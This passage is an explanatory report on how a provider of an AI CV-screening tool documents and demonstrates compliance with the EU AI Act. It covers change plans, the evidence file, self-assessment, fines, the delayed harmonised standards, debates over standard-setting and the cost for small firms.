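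A similar plan for the screening system might allow retraining every three months on verified applications of the same kind. The company would release the new version only if accuracy stayed above 91% on 3,000 test applications and above 88% for each group, and if the best known attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The plan would also specify who can stop a release and how to restore the previous version. It would not allow the company to add video analysis, use the system for promotion decisions or switch to an unspecified "newer model".

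The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. The AI Act lets providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the screening company would approve its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A broad definition saves work later, but the company can hardly claim to have assessed changes it described only vaguely. A plan that names the changes, tests and limits is easier to defend.

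As with monthly monitoring, the plan should require the company to compare every new version with the one it originally assessed. Otherwise, small permitted losses in performance could add up.

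## How compliance is shown and checked

A change plan like this belongs in a larger file of evidence, which the screening company must complete before it sells the system. For a recruitment tool, nobody outside the company has to approve the file beforehand, but an authority may ask for it years later, perhaps because a rejected applicant has complained. The file therefore has to make sense to someone who had no part in the work.

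### The evidence file

The AI Act spreads its requirements for the file over several articles and an annex.

| Document | Where the Act requires it | What it should contain for the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file | Article 9 | Foreseeable harms to applicants, how likely and severe they are, the measures against them, and the risk that remains |
| Technical documentation | Article 11 and Annex IV | The design, the data, the licensed model, the security measures, planned changes, and the standards applied |
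| Test reports | Annex IV | Accuracy overall and for each group, attack tests, and test logs, dated and signed by the people responsible |
| Instructions for use | Articles 13 and 15 | Declared accuracy and its metric, the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity, and known circumstances that could reduce them |
| Monitoring plan | Article 72 | The monthly samples, the alarm limits, and who responds |
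| Quality management system | Article 17 | Who is responsible for testing, data, suppliers, incidents and changes |

The documents have to agree. If the instructions give an accuracy of 92% and the report on the attack tests gives 91% with all the filters on, the company should declare the figure for the settings that employers receive. The instructions should also mention the lower accuracy on photographed CVs.

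The company must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, but the minimum for logs is six months. A test report from 2027 may therefore still be on file after the data behind it has been deleted. The company should store the test CVs, the scores and the exact release tested with each report, so that somebody can repeat the test. Invented CVs are easier to keep this long than real ones, because they contain no personal data.

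Once the file is complete, the company assesses the system against the Act. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. By signing, the company takes legal responsibility for the claim that the system complies.

### When an outside body has to check

Article 43 sets a different procedure for each type of high-risk system.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
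|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The screening company doesn't need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Under Annex VI, the company checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only once the relevant standards exist, so the delay in writing standards directly affects them.

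The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 clarified that a regulated product containing high-risk AI does not automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it. The Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products apply, so the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to continue.

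A national market surveillance authority can check an AI system after it goes on sale, even if no outside body checked it before. The authority can demand the documentation and the training and test data, and it can require corrections or take the system off the market. It can also request the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough.

The Omnibus moved some of this work to the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model. The screening company licenses its model from an unrelated firm, so it stays under national supervision. If that firm bought the screening business, supervision could move to the AI Office even if the system stayed the same.

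A provider that considers its recruitment tool exempt from the high-risk rules must document its reasons before selling the tool, and authorities can ask to see that documentation. The provider must also register the tool, because the Omnibus simplified registration but kept it mandatory.

### What a breach can cost

Article 99 sets maximum fines, and member states lay down the detailed rules. The maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The last column assumes that the screening company qualifies as small or medium-sized and has an annual turnover of €20 million.

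| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Maximum for the screening company |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 million |
| Breaking the duties of a provider, including Article 15 | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 |

Employers that break their duties as deployers face the same maximum penalty as providers. Authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and what the company did to limit the harm. A company that found a successful attack, recorded it and warned its customers should therefore fare better than one that deleted the result.

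The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament timeline of the law. But the company cannot breach Article 15 with a recruitment system until the duty begins on 2 December 2027. After that, an order to withdraw the system might cost the company more than the fine.

### Three routes to presumed compliance

Providers do not have to follow a standard. They can show in their own way that a system meets Article 15, but they then have to persuade the authority that their methods and limits were adequate. If a *presumption of conformity* applies, the authority assumes that the system meets the relevant requirements and needs evidence to conclude otherwise.

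**Harmonised standards** can cover any of the high-risk requirements, including accuracy and robustness, but each gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. The draft prEN 18282, for instance, deals with AI-specific attacks under Article 15(5). Even after the Commission cites it, a company that followed it fully would have no presumption of conformity for accuracy, consistent performance or the security of its administrators' passwords.

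**Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act** are the second option, under Article 42(2). If the EU has published the reference of a certification scheme in the Official Journal, a certificate or statement of conformity under that scheme creates a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate or statement covers them. The first European scheme, EUCC, was designed for products such as smart cards and firewalls. A certificate for the company's encryption hardware would show very little about whether the language model follows instructions in a CV.

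Under Article 12 of the **Cyber Resilience Act** (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024), a high-risk AI system is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if two conditions are met. The product and the manufacturer's processes must satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

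The rule applies only "in so far as those requirements are covered" by the declaration. If a company's declaration covers encryption, logins and security updates, but the company never analysed data poisoning, it has shown compliance with only part of Article 15(5). The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness in any case.

The route also depends on how the company sells its software. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including software that a customer installs and the remote services such a product needs. It would normally cover a version that employers install, but probably not a service that they open in a browser, so it could cover one customer's version and not another's even if both use the same model. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The AI Act's rules for recruitment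 apply from nine days earlier.

A high-risk AI system that is also on the Cyber Resilience Act's lists of important or critical products may need a third-party assessment of its cybersecurity, even where the AI Act alone would allow self-assessment. Ordinary recruitment software isn't on those lists.

### The standards in late 2026

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament counted one harmonised standard for the AI Act by October 2026. This was EN 18286, on quality management, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

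| Requirement | Standard | State | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 | Yes |
| Protection against AI-specific attacks (Article 15(5)) | prEN 18282 | Sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | EN 18229-4 | Work item opened in August 2026 | No |
| Robustness (Article 15) | EN 18229-5 | Work item opened in August 2026 | No |
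| General security of AI systems | EN 304 223 | Published, but not cited | No |

No part of Article 15 therefore has a harmonised standard yet. The screening company can gain a presumption that its quality management is sound, including matters such as who approves a test, but this presumption does not extend to whether the system passes.

An existing certificate may not help with quality management either. Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the European Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because it has a different concept of risk and a different overall objective.

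The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 in its catalogue entry. CEN-CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but national comments could delay publication, and the Commission has to assess the final text before citing it. If everything goes to plan, the company will have less than 11 months to adapt before its duties begin.

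The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on both, which leaves 16 months for drafting, comments, revision, assessment and citation. The cybersecurity draft took three years from the Commission's original request to reach the comment stage. The drafters can build on earlier work on both subjects, but it would be unwise for the company to count on having either standard in time.

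The European Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41, which would also create a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps, which would help the company choose its tests but would not create a presumption of conformity.

### Why ETSI's standard doesn't count

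Following EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of conformity, even though it is a European Standard. A harmonised standard has to respond to a request from the Commission, and the Commission addressed its request for the high-risk requirements to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, which published EN 304 223. Publication by a standards body is also not enough by itself. The Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard creates no presumption until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

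The Commission could in principle request a version of EN 304 223 from ETSI and cite it later, but the present text would probably need substantial changes first. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, reproducible tests, and requirements about the product rather than the company's competence or resources. But EN 304 223's requirement to "withstand" attacks has no pass mark, and the standard includes provisions on staff training.

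The publication of EN 40000-1-2 did not in itself create a presumption of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act.

### Delay, private drafting and paid access

Because of the delay, companies must design products without knowing which tests will count, and applicants must wait 16 months longer for the protection of the high-risk rules. The Omnibus acknowledges that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. However, an early standard of poor quality could be worse, since it would give legal protection to systems that had passed weak tests. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

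The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a more fundamental complaint to the Ombudsman, that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. The group counted 143 participants in JTC 21, the committee responsible, in questions that the European Commission (2025) answered that January. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society.

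The Commission, however, cites a questionnaire that the committee launched in March 2025, which indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half. The two counts may differ because people joined or left, because not everyone answered, or because campaigners classify as consultants some people who call themselves independent. Outsiders can't tell which, since the membership list omits professional affiliations and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

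The European Commission replies that writing standards requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, but they do not vote or draft. The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental interests and small firms. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament and member states can formally object to it.

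These answers are reasonable for questions such as how to verify a model file, but weaker when standard-setters have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Knowing how to measure an attack success rate gives someone no special authority to say how many honest applicants may lose an interview. The European Ombudsman pointed out that the standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the EU should not use standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values at all. That would protect democratic control, but legislators would have to make choices that they mostly left open in Article 15.

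Anyone who wants to read all of prEN 18282 has to buy it. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once a standard has been cited, and argues that releasing drafts and working papers earlier would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. A company therefore has to pay to read the draft while it can still influence the text.

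The European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court did not decide whether the public interest also extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, though such a request is not legally binding (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

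The law on standards may also change. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation with one that adds requirements on transparency and inclusiveness (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late for the first AI standards.

### Does the paperwork make systems safer?

A company could complete every section of the file and still sell a system that an attacker can fool with a hidden sentence. The self-assessment procedure increases this risk because it consists of examining documents and does not expressly require anyone to repeat a test. However, a precise test report gives an inspector something to check.

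Suppose the company reports that its strongest known attack works on fewer than 1% of unsuitable applicants' CVs. An inspector tries the same attack on 50 new CVs, drawn at random from the same kind of applicant, and it works on five. If the true rate were 1%, five or more successes would happen in only about one in 7,000 checks, so a day's work is enough to cast serious doubt on the claim. Confirming the claim is harder. If all 50 attempts fail, the inspector can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%.

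There is little direct evidence on how well such checks work for AI, but earlier security rules offer some clues. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2018) compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which included security measures, with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer external breaches at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental internal breaches rose in the short term and fell later, and there was no clear effect on malicious insiders. These hospitals vouched for themselves, as the screening company will, and the results suggest that a declaration can accompany real improvement but that one declaration is not enough.

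Disclosure rules seem to have had a modest effect. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that US laws requiring companies to report data breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by 6.1% on average. Those laws gave companies a reason to avoid breaches but did not specify which controls to use.

An outside auditor may be no more reliable than the company itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from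 a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than resistance to prompt injection, but the conflict of interest is similar. Although EU law requires notified bodies to be independent and competent, AI providers choose and pay them. Extending outside assessment to recruitment systems might therefore achieve less than having authorities retest a random selection of those systems.

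### The cost for small firms

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9% of the price in total. The estimate predates the standards, and the testing and monitoring in the screening example would probably cost more. Re-rating 400 applications a month takes 480 hours a year, and two testers working for ten days add 160 hours. At an illustrative rate of €50 an hour, the total is €32,000 a year, excluding documentation and repairs.

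The €32,000 hardly changes with the company's size, because the margin of error depends mainly on the number of applications in the sample. A competitor with a tenth of the customers needs almost as many applications, about 400. The sum is 0.16% of revenue for a firm with a turnover of €20 million, but 6.4% for one with €500,000. Small firms could leave the market, and employers would then depend on fewer suppliers, so one successful trick would work at more employers.

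The Omnibus mostly reduces paperwork for smaller firms. It extends a simplified form of quality management, previously reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees, to all small and medium-sized companies. Article 15 still applies to them in full. Lower requirements for small firms would shift the risk to job applicants, who can lose an interview just as easily through a small company's mistake.

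Shared test material would reduce the cost of testing without lowering the requirement. An authority or trade association could maintain a set of invented CVs and known attacks for several providers, though each would still need private tests of its own. Small firms can also develop and test systems under an authority's supervision in regulatory sandboxes. Each member state has until 2 August 2027 to open at least one. If a state waits until then, a recruitment provider will have four months to use the sandbox before the high-risk rules apply.
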